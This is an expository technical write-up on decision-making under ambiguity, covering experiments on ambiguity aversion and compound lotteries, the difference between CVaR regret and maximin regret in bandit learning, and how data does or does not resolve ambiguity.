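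Berger and Bosetti, in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, interviewed 80 people involved in climate policy, most of them negotiators, at the 2015 Paris climate conference, and ran a similar experiment with 189 students in Milan. Participants compared an urn holding 50 red and 50 black balls with three others, and could say that they were indifferent. In the compound urn, a coin toss made all the balls red or all black. For the expert urn, one expert said that all the balls were red and another that all were black. The ambiguous urn held 100 balls in an unknown mix.

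The next table compares the three studies. "Neutral" means giving equal value to the bets with known and unknown odds.

| Participants | Reduced compound lotteries but not neutral | Neutral but did not reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Halevy, 142 people | 1 of 23 | 6 of 28 |
| Abdellaoui and colleagues, 115 students | 4 of 17 | 17 of 30 |
| Berger and Bosetti, 80 policymakers | 24 of 41 | 5 of 22 |
| Berger and Bosetti, 189 students | 102 of 134 | 7 of 39 |

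Among the Milan students, 24% of those who reduced the compound lottery were neutral to ambiguity, compared with 21% of all students, so reducing the lottery was a very weak predictor of a student's attitude to ambiguity. How students treated the expert urn was a much better predictor. Of the 59 who treated it like the known urn, 27 were neutral to ambiguity, compared with 12 of the other 130. Among the policymakers, 15 of the 23 who treated the two urns alike were neutral, compared with 7 of the other 57.

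The compound-urn results are weak evidence against Segal's account, because this is the all-or-nothing case, in which the two-stage rule also predicts indifference. Someone who follows that rule would be counted in the table as reducing compound lotteries. The expert-urn results are stronger evidence against his account. If participants trusted the experts equally and considered only an all-red or an all-black urn, the two-stage rule predicts indifference there too, but 41 of the 80 policymakers and 118 of the 189 students preferred the known urn. Some of them may have suspected that both experts were wrong and that the urn was mixed, in which case the two-stage rule could explain their choice.

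Berger and Bosetti's *Ellsberg re-revisited*, an earlier version of the study, also tested the worst-case rule. Students chose between various sure amounts and a bet that would pay €25 according to one expert and €4 according to the other. A worst-case agent whose credal set includes full confidence in each expert should value the bet at €4 and take any larger sure amount. Only 2 of 169 students always took the sure amount, or 9 if we include those who switched at the last choice. This rules out the most pessimistic form of the rule for nearly all the students, but it doesn't rule out a narrower credal set that gives each expert some chance of being right.

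Two larger surveys suggest that attitudes to compound lotteries and ambiguity are correlated across people. Dean and Ortoleva (2019), in *The empirical relationship between nonstandard economic behaviors*, measured 11 behaviours in 190 people and found a strong correlation between aversion to compound lotteries and aversion to ambiguity. The 11 behaviours, listed in an earlier version, *Is it All Connected?* (Dean and Ortoleva, 2015), include two Allais-type effects. Segal's account suggests that these should also correlate with ambiguity aversion, but the 2019 abstract doesn't mention a strong correlation between them. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Econographics*, measured 21 behaviours in a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, and later researchers cite an earlier version of the paper as confirming the link between attitudes to compound lotteries and ambiguity.

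### Why the studies disagree

One reason is that the experimenters set different standards for reduction. Halevy required people to name exactly the same price for three urns, including one with eleven possible compositions, and about 16% did. Berger and Bosetti set an easier test, a single comparison with a coin toss, and 71% of the Milan students passed.

Errors can also create a link between the two attitudes. Halevy used the price of the five-five urn to judge both, so a person who misjudged that price would seem to violate reduction and to care about ambiguity. A person who worked out that every bet was worth half the prize would pass both tests. Seventeen of Halevy's participants named exactly half the prize for all four urns, and they account for much of the association, although it remains significant without them.

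The payment method may also affect whether people violate reduction. Berger and Bosetti cite an experiment by Glenn Harrison and colleagues in which people violated reduction when they made many choices and were paid for one at random, but not when they made only one choice. Paying for a random choice turns the whole experiment into a compound lottery, which complicates a test of how people treat compound lotteries.

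Participants' mathematical training also seems to matter. In the study by Abdellaoui and colleagues, engineers were no more likely than other students to reduce compound lotteries (about 15% of each group did). But among those who did, 4 of the 11 engineers were still ambiguity-averse, compared with none of the 6 other students. These numbers are too small to be strong evidence on their own.

In *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion*, Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti tested the idea on 84 actuaries at a professional congress and 125 students. Participants bet on the colour of a card from one of six decks, one of which was half red and half black. The experimenters measured how much of a bet's value participants would give up to use that deck instead of each of the other five.

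| Deck | Actuaries | Students |
|---|---|---|
| All red or all black, with even odds | −1% | 1% |
| 25% or 75% red, with even odds | 2% | 14% |
| All red or all black, with unknown odds | 12% | 13% |
| 25% or 75% red, with unknown odds | 11% | 18% |
| Any mix of red and black | 19% | 19% |

The actuaries showed almost no aversion to the compound lotteries with known odds, yet they disliked the fully unknown deck as much as the students did. Aversion to the harder compound lottery and aversion to the unknown deck had a correlation of 0.48 among students and 0.11 among actuaries, and the second figure is not significantly different from zero. Measurement error doesn't explain the gap, which widened when Aydogan and colleagues used repeated measurements to correct for such error. The corrected correlations were 0.92 for students and 0.06 for actuaries. The actuaries were also older and more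 educated, and they played for higher stakes, so training may not be the only cause.

The loophole in the expert urn doesn't apply to the deck that is all red or all black with unknown odds, because participants knew this deck couldn't be mixed. They could also bet on whichever colour they thought more likely. Under the two-stage rule, a bet on this deck is therefore worth at least as much as one on the half-red deck, but both groups would pay to avoid it. To explain this, a defender of Segal's account has to add a third stage, in which people are unsure how likely each deck is.

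The results don't fit the rival rules perfectly either. With unknown odds, the worst-case and smooth rules both imply that the all-or-nothing deck should be no more attractive than the 25%-or-75% deck, because its possible compositions are further apart. But the students disliked the 25%-or-75% deck more. They may have disliked the extra calculation it required as well as the unknown odds, which would also explain their reaction to the harder compound lottery.

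### A design that would separate the explanations

The experiments give good evidence that compound-lottery aversion and ambiguity aversion often occur together, at least among students, but weaker evidence that one causes the other. In people with a lot of training in probability, the two seem largely separate, which is hard to explain if ambiguity aversion is only a failure to multiply probabilities.

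A better test would start from the matched decks, since each pair differs only in whether participants know the odds. It would also give the same people the two Allais pairs and measure every attitude at least twice. Segal's account implies that people with stronger Allais-type attitudes show larger gaps between the five-five urn and the harder compound lotteries, and similar gaps for unknown odds. If the gaps for unknown odds have little relation to either Allais-type attitudes or the compound-lottery gaps, ambiguity aversion needs a separate explanation.

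The experiment should also vary the probability of winning, because two attitudes that look alike at even odds might differ at other odds. Most of these studies used bets with even odds, but in a separate experiment with 94 people, Abdellaoui and colleagues found that aversion to compound lotteries grew with the chance of winning. For a €50 prize, people valued the compound lottery €0.36 less than the simple one when the chance was 1/12, and €2.23 less when it was 11/12. To check whether random payment distorts the results, a separate group could make only one choice each.

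The most direct test would be to teach a random half of the participants to reduce compound lotteries, then retest everyone. If ambiguity aversion comes from a failure to reduce, it should largely disappear in the group that was taught. Abdellaoui and colleagues cite later work by Halevy in which 20% to 30% of people still treated known and unknown odds differently after such a lesson. For those people, at least, a mistake in multiplying probabilities is an unlikely explanation.

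## Whether a regret guarantee for one rule holds for the other

CVaR agents and worst-case agents behave differently in the Allais and Ellsberg problems. A regret guarantee for one also doesn't generally hold for the other, because the two definitions of regret measure different things. Researchers have found learners for each rule whose regret per round shrinks toward zero, and the CVaR of an arm equals a worst-case average over a set of distributions, but these results don't guarantee that one algorithm will work for both kinds of agent.

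### The two definitions

For a bandit, Wang and colleagues define CVaR regret over N rounds as

Σ [ max over x of CVaR_a(P_x) − CVaR_a(P_xₙ) ],

where P_x is the reward distribution of arm x and xₙ is the arm the learner plays in round n. Nature draws every reward from the chosen arm's distribution, which never changes. The rewards themselves don't appear in the formula. A learner that plays G has the same regret for that round whether it receives 1 or 0.

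Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe the imprecise bandit as a game in which an adversary picks the true hypothesis and then, in each round, a distribution from the chosen arm's credal set. If V* is the maximin value of the true hypothesis, the maximin regret is

N V* − E[r₁ + … + r_N].

A regret guarantee is a limit on this quantity that holds for every hypothesis in the class and every adversary.

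| | CVaR regret | Maximin regret |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark per round | Highest CVaR of any arm | Highest worst-case expected reward of any arm |
| What the learner gets credit for | The CVaR of the arm it plays | The reward it receives |
| What nature may do | Draw from one fixed distribution per arm | Choose from the arm's credal set in every round, knowing the history and the arm |
| What the expectation averages over | The learner's choices of arm | The learner's choices, nature's choices and the luck of each draw |

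CVaR regret applies the same measure to the benchmark and to the learner, so it is never negative. Maximin regret subtracts actual rewards from a pessimistic benchmark. When the environment is more favorable than the worst case, a learner can earn more than the benchmark and so have negative regret.

### S and G alone

Suppose the agent has only arms S and G and knows both reward distributions. Each credal set then contains a single distribution, so the maximin value is the higher of the two means, 0.6. The CVaR level is 25%.

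| Policy | CVaR regret per round | Maximin regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| Always S | 0 | 0.3 |
| Always G | 0.3 | 0 |
| Each arm half the time | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Every play of G adds 0.3 to the CVaR regret, and every play of S adds 0.3 to the maximin regret, so the two regrets add up to 0.3N for any learner. If a learner keeps its CVaR regret below 300 over 10,000 rounds, it plays G fewer than 1,000 times, and its maximin regret is more than 2,700. More data wouldn't change this, because the learner already knows everything about both arms.

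### CVaR sets as hypotheses

A designer could try to build risk aversion into the hypotheses. The CVaR of an arm is its lowest expected reward over its dual set, which contains every distribution whose probabilities are at most 1/a times the original ones. If a hypothesis uses each arm's dual set as that arm's credal set, the arm's worst-case expected reward is its CVaR. This translation and the next one are derived from the published definitions and are not themselves published results.

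At the 25% level, the dual set of S contains only the sure reward of 0.3, while the dual set of G contains every success probability from 0 to 1. S therefore gives the maximin value, 0.3, which is the same benchmark a CVaR agent would use.

The translation fails because maximin regret still counts the rewards the learner actually receives. The real G still gives a reward 60% of the time, which the hypothesis allows. A learner that plays G averages 0.6 per round against a benchmark of 0.3, so its maximin regret is −0.3 per round, while its CVaR regret is 0.3.

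A learner that always played G would have no guarantee, because an adversary could set all of G's rewards to zero. Exp3, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, does have one. It gives each arm a weight and picks arms at random, favoring those with higher weights. After each round, it divides the reward by the probability of having picked that arm, which makes up for arms it seldom tries. It then increases the arm's weight exponentially in the result. For K arms with rewards between 0 and 1, a standard bound is that Exp3's expected total over N rounds falls short of the total from any fixed arm by at most 2√(KN ln K). With two arms and a million rounds, that is about 2,355.

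Exp3 therefore earns at least 300,000 − 2,355 whatever the adversary does with G, so its maximin regret is at most 0.0024 per round. Always playing G would earn 600,000 in the real environment, so Exp3 must earn at least 597,645 there and can play S at most about 7,850 times on average. Its CVaR regret is then at least 297,645, close to the maximum of 300,000, even though it meets the translated guarantee with almost no maximin regret.

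*On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that risk-sensitive decision problems involve no adversary, so nobody forces G's reward to be 0. If a designer trained the learner in a simulation that drew every reward from the worst distribution in the dual set, G would give a reward of 0 on every play and the two regrets would be equal. However, the designer would already have to know G's distribution to build that simulation.

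When the distribution of G is unknown, the translation works even less well, because the class needs a dual set for every candidate distribution. A candidate that gives G a success probability of 0.9 has a dual set from 0.6 to 1. The real G pays with probability 0.6 in every round, which is within this set, so the hypothesis is true of the environment under Appel and Kosoy's definition. Its maximin value is 0.6, so a learner with low regret for the whole class must earn about 0.6 per round, and to do that it has to play G. The same happens with any arm that pays 1 with a fixed probability p and otherwise 0, because the candidate with success probability 1 − a(1 − p) has a dual set that starts at p. The learner therefore maximizes the mean, whatever the CVaR level a is.

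Related research on smoothed adversaries, which Kosoy and Pathak discuss, already uses sets like these. A smoothed adversary may choose only distributions whose density relative to a fixed base distribution is at most 1/σ. These distributions form the CVaR dual set at level σ. The learner knows this set in advance, and regret compares the learner with the best hypothesis in hindsight. Limiting the adversary makes learning easier but doesn't make the learner averse to low rewards.

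### CVaR as the reward function

Kosoy's framework offers another route. The reward can be any function of the arm and the outcome that is convex in the outcome and not too steep. When there are finitely many outcomes, she represents each one as a corner of the set of all probability distributions over them. The other points are mixtures of outcomes, so a reward function can assign a number to a whole distribution.

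CVaR is a suitable function because it is convex in the reward distribution. At 25%, the designer also has to halve the rewards to keep the function within Kosoy's limit on steepness, but the numbers below are for unscaled rewards.

Let the possible outcomes be payoffs of 0, 0.3 and 1, and suppose that under one hypothesis the average outcome of G is a mixture of 40% zeros and 60% ones. Nature could reach this average in many ways, but because CVaR is convex, the expected reward is lowest when the outcome is the mixture itself, which has a CVaR of 0. S has a value of 0.3, so the benchmark is again correct, this time without dual sets.

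But each play gives the learner a single payoff, never a mixture, and the CVaR of a sure payoff is the payoff itself. Playing G therefore brings rewards of 0 and 1 that average 0.6, so the learner can again beat the benchmark this way. Kosoy points out that adding outcomes to the model only gives nature more options, so a regret bound for the larger model also holds for the original. The benchmark of 0 for G depends on one of those extra options, which never occurs when a real arm is played.

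Her algorithm, IUCB, does better than the guarantee requires. It plays the arm with the best worst-case reward under its most promising hypothesis, which here is the arm with the highest CVaR. When both arms are known, it plays S. She also proves a stronger result than the theorem. She averages the outcomes over a cycle in which the learner plays one arm, and shows that the reward at that average outcome is close to the benchmark. By convexity, the average reward is at least as high as the reward at the average outcome.

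Suppose a cycle of 1,000 plays of G yields 600 ones. The average reward is 0.6, but the reward at the average outcome, which is the CVaR of those 1,000 payoffs, is 0. With fixed distributions and long cycles, the reward at the average outcome is a good estimate of the arm's CVaR. The proof therefore appears to give IUCB a bound on CVaR regret of order √N, ignoring logarithms. Exp3 satisfies the same maximin guarantee but has no such bound, so low maximin regret alone does not guarantee low CVaR regret.

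A designer could also redefine a round as several plays of the same arm. The outcome is then a small sample from the arm's distribution, and the reward is the sample's CVaR.

| Plays of G per round | Expected CVaR of the sample at 25% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.01 |

S gives 0.3 for every sample size, so the learner prefers S once a round has at least three plays. Small samples make G look better than it is because they often contain no zeros. Rivera Cardoso and Xu mention repeating an action until its CVaR becomes clear, but set this approach aside because they found better algorithms.

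### When nature can change an arm

We may not be able to use CVaR regret to judge how well a learner would do in an unpredictable environment, because the regret may not be defined there. Its formula needs a distribution P_x for each arm, and an arm has no single distribution if nature can choose a new one in every round.

For example, an arm might pay 1 in each of 500 rounds and then 0.2 in each of the next 500. The CVaR of a single round is 1 in the first half and 0.2 in the second, which averages to 0.6. The 25% CVaR of all 1,000 rewards pooled together is 0.2. Either 0.6 or 0.2 could serve as the benchmark. If nature also reacts to the learner's choices, the rewards from always playing the arm might differ from both.

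One solution is to compare the learner with the best choice in each round, which is called dynamic regret. *Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels* proves such bounds for CVaR. For a learner that takes enough samples, one bound grows as

N^(4/5) V^(1/5),

ignoring logarithms, where V measures the total change in the environment and in the agent's risk level. Over a million rounds, V = 100 gives about 0.16 per round before constants. If V grows in proportion to N, so does the bound, and the guarantee becomes useless. An adversary that switches U between 0.4 and 0.8 in every round causes exactly this kind of change.

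Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, compare the learner's CVaR with a chosen target instead of with the best choice. They explain that the usual kind of regret doesn't apply directly because CVaR isn't an average of per-round losses. They apply their method to investment portfolios and to limiting toxic text from language models. The learner adjusts a single number, and an adversary can choose the loss function after seeing it. The learner still keeps the CVaR of all its losses below the target, apart from an excess that shrinks as 1/√N. Similar methods for the average loss typically achieve 1/N.

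The method assumes that a low enough setting always gives the smallest possible loss. Of the three arms, only S offers this safety, and it can't meet a CVaR target above 0.3. The result therefore limits an agent's losses if a safe option exists, but it doesn't show that the agent chose as well as it could have.

### Worst-case CVaR

Another way to define a benchmark is to apply CVaR to each distribution in an arm's credal set and take the lowest value:

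min over P in C of CVaR_a(P).

This rule separates risk from ambiguity, because *a* sets the aversion to low rewards and *C* describes what the agent doesn't know about the odds. The table shows the rule applied to the three arms, where U's probability can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8.

| CVaR level | S | G | U | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | G, U, S |
| 75% | 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.2 | G, S, U |
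| 50% | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | S, G, U |
| 25% | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | S, then G and U tie |

At 75%, the combined rule ranks U last because U has both variable rewards and unknown odds. Neither part of the rule ranks U last on its own. CVaR with U at 0.6 ranks G and U equally, both above S, and the worst-case expected reward also ranks U above S.

Ni and Lai (2024) study this criterion for problems with many steps in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk*. When the designer fixes the sets of distributions in advance, they use the coherence of CVaR to turn the problem into an ordinary risk-sensitive one, which existing methods can solve. They introduce a risk measure, NCVaR, for sets that depend on the state and action, and prove that optimizing it is equivalent to optimizing the worst-case CVaR.

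Worst-case CVaR is also the lowest expected reward over a larger set. At the 75% level, the set for U runs from 0.2 to 1. Giving these larger sets to an infra-Bayesian learner would lead to the same problem as before. The benchmark would be 0.47, from G. If U stays at 0.5, a learner that always plays U earns more than the benchmark, even though the CVaR of U is only 0.33.

The designer can solve this by changing the reward as well. Before each round, let the learner choose a threshold b along with the arm, and replace the reward r with the score

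s = b − (1/a) max(b − r, 0).

The CVaR of a distribution is the highest expected score that any threshold gives. Rivera Cardoso and Xu use a score of this kind for arms with fixed distributions because the learner can calculate it from a single reward. The extension to credal sets is another derivation from the published definitions.

Treat every pair of an arm and a threshold as an option in Kosoy and Pathak's game, with s as the reward. The expected score is concave in b and linear in P, so a minimax theorem lets us swap the order of maximizing over b and minimizing over P. If C_x is the credal set of arm x, the maximin value is therefore

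V* = max over x of min over P in C_x of CVaR_a(P),

which is the highest worst-case CVaR. If Pₙ is the distribution that nature uses in round n and R is the learner's maximin regret in the new game, then

(1/N) Σ E[CVaR_a(Pₙ)] ≥ V* − R/N.

The inequality holds because an expected score never exceeds the CVaR of the distribution it is computed from. A low maximin regret now guarantees a high average CVaR, even against an adversary. Playing G no longer beats the benchmark at 25%. With a threshold of 1, G scores either 1 or −3, averaging −0.6, and the best threshold, 0, gives only 0.

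The drawback is a wider range of scores, up to 1/a, which slows learning. With payoffs of 0, 0.3 and 1, the learner needs only three thresholds, so it has nine options. At a = 25%, the regret bound for Exp3 is about 35,600 over a million rounds, or 0.036 per round. At a = 1%, the range is 25 times as wide and the bound is 0.89 per round, which is too large to be useful.

This guarantee covers the average of each round's CVaR, not the CVaR of all the rewards pooled together. With the arm that gives a reward of 1 for 500 rounds and 0.2 for another 500, a learner that moves its threshold from 1 to 0.2 has an average score of 0.6, but the pooled rewards have a CVaR of 0.2. Chen and colleagues want to control the pooled losses, so they need thresholds that do neither much worse nor much better than the best fixed threshold.

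### Similar names for different quantities

Some papers combine CVaR and regret without measuring CVaR regret. *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes*, for example, applies CVaR to the learner's total regret. If regret means lost expected reward and only S and G are available, a learner that always plays G has zero regret in every run, so the CVaR of its regret is also zero.

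*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines Bayesian risk regret, which scores each arm by the outer CVaR over the learner's current posterior and compares the chosen arm with the highest-scoring arm. With equal weights on 0.4 and 0.8 for U and a CVaR level of 25%, G has the highest score. A learner that always plays G never changes these scores, so its Bayesian risk regret stays at zero even if U pays 80% of the time. Bayesian risk regret measures caution about hypotheses, and it reduces to ordinary regret in expected reward when the agent knows the odds.

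### What does transfer

The two original definitions agree when each arm has one fixed distribution and the CVaR level is 1. CVaR is then the mean, the maximin value is the highest mean, and both expected regrets equal the ordinary expected regret.

At lower levels, a CVaR guarantee still implies something about average reward, because an arm's CVaR is never higher than its mean. With fixed distributions,

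N max over x of CVaR_a(P_x) − E[r₁ + … + r_N] ≤ expected CVaR regret.

A learner with no CVaR regret at the 25% level must therefore average at least 0.3 per round when S is available. A high mean implies much less about CVaR. If rewards are at most 1 and their mean is m, the CVaR at level a is at least 1 − (1 − m)/a. At 25%, this lower bound is positive only if m is above 0.75, and the mean of G is 0.6.

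A guarantee can also transfer when one arm is best by both rules. At CVaR levels above about 57%, G has both a higher CVaR and a higher mean than S. At 75%, each play of S adds 0.17 to the CVaR regret and 0.3 to the regret in expected reward, so the regret in expected reward is always 1.8 times the CVaR regret. At 60%, the factor is 9, because the CVaRs of S and G are nearly equal and each play of S adds little CVaR regret.

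The shared best arm must be best under the distributions that nature uses. Suppose U pays with probability 0.8 in every round, but the agent's only hypothesis allows any probability from 0.4 to 0.8. A learner that always plays G has no maximin regret. But at the 75% level, U has a CVaR of 0.73 and G has a CVaR of 0.47, so the learner's CVaR regret is 0.27 per round.

If every arm pays 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise, no arm has a higher CVaR than the arm with the highest mean. Lowering the success probability reduces CVaR at level a by at most 1/a times as much as it reduces the mean, so CVaR regret is at most 1/a times ordinary regret, or four times at 25%. A bound on CVaR regret doesn't bound ordinary regret. If the agent can choose between G and a version of U with its success probability fixed at 0.4, both have a CVaR of 0 at 25%, so always playing U causes no CVaR regret but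 loses 0.2 in expected reward per round.

A regret guarantee transfers much more easily when CVaR is applied to the agent's total reward. With S and G over a million rounds, Exp3 loses at most 2,355 in expectation compared with always playing G. Its average loss in the worst quarter of runs is then at most four times that, or about 9,400. Bad luck in the individual draws can lower the CVaR of the total by at most about 850 more. The CVaR of its total at 25% is therefore at least 589,700, nearly twice the 300,000 that S would give. The same learner has almost the largest possible CVaR regret when CVaR is applied to each round separately.

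## What data can remove and what it cannot

An agent learns more about an arm's reward distribution from more plays, but those plays don't make the next reward less variable. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to success probabilities of 0.4 and 0.8 for arm U, and watches someone else play it. The true probability is 0.8, and U succeeds in exactly 80% of the plays.

| Plays of U | Weight on 0.4 | Smooth value, α = 10 | CVaR of the next reward at 25% |
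|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.47 | 0 |
| 5 | 16% | 0.58 | 0 |
| 10 | 3% | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.1% | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The smooth agent's caution about U is almost gone after 20 plays, because it now puts hardly any weight on 0.4. The CVaR agent also values U more, since U pays more often than it expected, but never above 0.2. It would still prefer S after a million plays, because a fifth of U's rewards will always be zero.

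Ambiguity fades correctly only if the posterior is consistent, meaning it concentrates on the truth as data accumulate. *Do Bayesians learn their way out of ambiguity?* (Zimper, 2011) cites a theorem by Joseph Doob that guarantees consistency for almost every success probability the prior allows, if trials are independent and the probability is fixed. The prior has to allow the true value. If U's true probability is 0.6, the agent in the table becomes almost certain that it is 0.4, because a long run with 60% successes is more likely under 0.4 than under 0.8. The ambiguity fades, but the agent then undervalues U by 0.2.

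A worst-case agent needs a rule for discarding theories, since no finite number of plays makes 0.4 impossible. *Learning Under Ambiguity* (Epstein and Schneider, 2007) lets the agent discard any theory whose likelihood is below a chosen fraction of the best theory's. If that fraction is 10%, the agent keeps 0.4 after five plays, when its likelihood is 19% of the best theory's, and discards it after ten, when the figure is 3.5%. From then on, the worst-case agent also values U at 0.8.

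### Agents that stop exploring

An agent that has to gather its own data may never collect enough. Suppose the alternative to U is an arm that always yields 0.5. The smooth agent with α = 10 values U at 0.468, so if it considers only the next round, it takes the steady 0.5. It learns nothing about U, so it makes the same choice in every later round. If U's true probability is 0.8, the agent loses an average of 0.3 per round. A Bayesian agent with the same prior would value U at 0.6 and try it in the first round.

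A CVaR agent at 25% would also never try U, but it loses nothing by its own standard, because it values U at 0.2 at most. The smooth agent would switch to U as soon as someone told it the true probability.

Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases*, call such situations "certainty traps". They study a smooth agent that cares about future rewards and makes only plans it will actually carry out. Under their assumptions, its actions and beliefs settle with probability 1. Its final action is the best one for a single round given its beliefs, and its beliefs about the results of that action are correct. Its beliefs about actions it has stopped taking can still be wrong. An agent that takes the steady 0.5 forever, and still thinks 0.4 and 0.8 equally likely for U, meets both conditions.

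Battigalli, Cerreia Vioglio and colleagues (2015) prove in *Self-confirming equilibrium and model uncertainty* that more ambiguity aversion makes more of these outcomes possible. The agent knows the odds of actions it has tested, so greater ambiguity aversion makes only the untested ones less attractive. With equal weights on 0.4 and 0.8, the short-sighted agent gets stuck on the steady 0.5 only if α is above about 6.1.

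### When a forward-looking agent explores

An agent that plans ahead can count what it might learn as part of an arm's value. Suppose it has 100 rounds and considers testing U by playing it ten times. If U pays at least seven times, the agent will play it for the remaining 90 rounds, and otherwise it will take the steady 0.5 for those rounds. This plan averages 0.485 per round if U's probability is 0.4, and 0.767 if it is 0.8. A smooth agent that applies φ to these averages values the plan at 0.549, so it prefers the test to the steady 0.5.

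If the agent instead applies φ to the expected totals, 48.5 and 76.7, with α still at 10, it refuses the test. At these stakes, the exponential φ makes the agent so cautious that it values the plan at 48.6, less than the sure 50. A longer horizon therefore doesn't always make a smooth agent explore.

A worst-case agent's choice depends on the priors in its set. If a prior gives weight w to 0.8, the plan has an expected average of

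0.485 + 0.282w,

which is above 0.5 when w is more than about 5.3%. The agent prefers the test to the steady 0.5 if every prior in its set gives 0.8 more weight than that. If the set includes certainty that U pays with probability 0.4, no horizon is long enough, because under that prior the test can only lose.

Economists often describe this trade-off with the Gittins index. An arm's index is the steady reward that the agent would value as much as the option to try the arm, counting what it might learn. Li (2019), in *The K-armed bandit problem with multiple priors*, proves that a worst-case agent can also choose arms by an index. This index is never higher than the lowest of the indices computed separately for each prior in the agent's set. More ambiguity about an arm reduces the agent's incentive to try it, while more ambiguity about the other arms increases that incentive. Li suggests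 that ambiguity could explain why people experiment too little with new technologies and products.

*Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem* (Pourbabaee, 2021) calculates how confident an agent must be before it tries an ambiguous arm. One arm has a known return. The other, ambiguous arm has a high or low return plus noise, and the agent distrusts its model of the noise. The agent plays the ambiguous arm only while its belief in the high return is above a threshold, which rises with its ambiguity aversion. In the last period of a simple example, the known return is 1, the ambiguous arm's is 0 or 2, and the noise could average −0.5 or 0.5. To play the ambiguous arm, the agent needs to be more than 75% sure of the high return, compared with 50% if it knew the noise averaged zero.

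A cautious agent can value information highly and still avoid experimenting to get it. Before a single choice between U and the steady 0.5, a Bayesian would pay up to 0.05 to learn U's probability. The smooth agent would pay up to 0.064, because knowing the probability lets it avoid U in the bad case. Anderson (2012) predicted this combination and found it in a laboratory experiment with six two-armed bandits. Participants had lower Gittins indexes than optimal but paid more than the optimal amount to learn an arm's true mean. Pourbabaee similarly finds that an agent with access to an unambiguous expert requires more confidence before it tries the ambiguous arm.

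Other experiments also suggest that ambiguity discourages people from exploring more than risk does. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2011), in *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty*, gave people six arms whose probabilities sometimes jumped, so uncertainty about the odds kept returning. A model with a penalty for this uncertainty fitted their choices better than one with a bonus for exploring it. In *Learning-by-Doing in an Ambiguous Environment*, participants' attitudes to ambiguity, but not to risk, predicted their behaviour in a separate exploration game. A designer doesn't have to copy this behaviour. The IUCB algorithm, for example, explores because it is optimistic about which hypothesis is true.

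### Ambiguity that never fades

So far, U's probability has been fixed. Epstein and Schneider use three versions of an urn to show what changes when it isn't. Each urn holds five balls, which can be black or white. A fair coin toss decides the colour of one of them, the coin ball. The agent bets on black and sees one draw per round.

| The other four balls | Chance of black before any draws | Long-run chance if the coin ball is black |
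|---|---|---|
| Two black and two white | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| At least one of each colour, same balls every round | 0.3 to 0.7 | The observed frequency |
| At least one of each colour, new balls every round | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 |

If the urn keeps the same balls every round, the agent can eventually learn its contents and treat its odds as known. If the balls are replaced each round, a different administrator fills the urn each time without knowing what happened before. The agent can still learn the colour of the coin ball, but not what the next administrator will do. In the long run, it faces the same range of odds as it does with arm U.

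After a single black draw, a worst-case agent that hasn't discarded any theories puts the chance of another black draw at no less than 0.333 if the balls stay the same, and no less than 0.314 if they change. The second figure is lower because the agent can suspect that the first urn had three black balls besides the coin ball and that the next will have only one.

In Epstein and Schneider's model, the agent tries to learn a parameter but doesn't try to narrow down a set of likelihoods. A likelihood gives the probability of each observation for a given parameter, and any likelihood in the set may apply in any round. Epstein and Schneider prove that if the observed frequencies converge and one parameter fits them best, the agent becomes certain of that parameter. The set of likelihoods stays the same size, so the remaining ambiguity is permanent.

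The best-fitting parameter isn't always the true one. Suppose the coin ball is white and every administrator happens to add three black balls. The agent sees 60% black draws and, by Epstein and Schneider's criterion, concludes that the coin ball is black. It then believes the next draw has at least a 0.4 probability of being black. The true minimum is 0.2, so a worst-case agent that learns the wrong parameter can stop guarding against probabilities between 0.2 and 0.4.

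In Epstein and Schneider's application to the stock market, both kinds of ambiguity appear in one formula. The investor's range for the average monthly return extends on either side of the past average by

λ + σ√(−2 ln q)/√T.

Here σ is the monthly volatility, T is the number of months of data, and q is the fraction used to discard theories. λ measures the part of the return that changes for reasons the investor doesn't understand. With σ at 5.5% and q at 10%, the second term falls from 1.2 percentage points after 100 months to 0.4 after 900, while λ never shrinks. As the range narrows, the ambiguity-averse investor tends to buy more stocks. A Bayesian with logarithmic utility who can trade continuously holds the same portfolio whether the past average comes from ten or fifty years of data.

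The model's main weakness is that the agent has to decide in advance what it can't learn. Zimper calls the set of likelihoods "rather ad hoc". Epstein and Schneider reply that Bayesians also decide this in advance, by assuming that they can learn everything about the process. Data may not settle which assumption is right. For example, 600 successes in 1,000 plays of U are equally consistent with a fixed probability of 0.6 and with 500 plays at 0.4 and 500 at 0.8 in an unknown order.

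### Updating that increases ambiguity

Zimper shows that data can even increase ambiguity when the process is fixed. His agent has an ordinary prior but doesn't fully trust it. It gives weight 1 − δ to the prior's estimate and weight δ to a mixture of the best and worst possible values. After data D, under the full Bayesian rule, which is one of the standard ways to update such beliefs, the weight on doubt becomes

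δ / (δ + (1 − δ)π(D)),

where π(D) is the probability that the prior gave to the data. If the agent's prior treats every success probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then every number of successes in n trials is also equally likely, so π(D) is 1/(n + 1). This shrinks toward zero as n grows, and the weight on doubt rises toward 1.

The table follows an agent that starts with δ = 10%, thinks only of the worst case, and sees 80% successes.

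| Trials | Weight on doubt | Estimated success probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.45 |
| 10 | 55% | 0.34 |
| 100 | 92% | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.01 |

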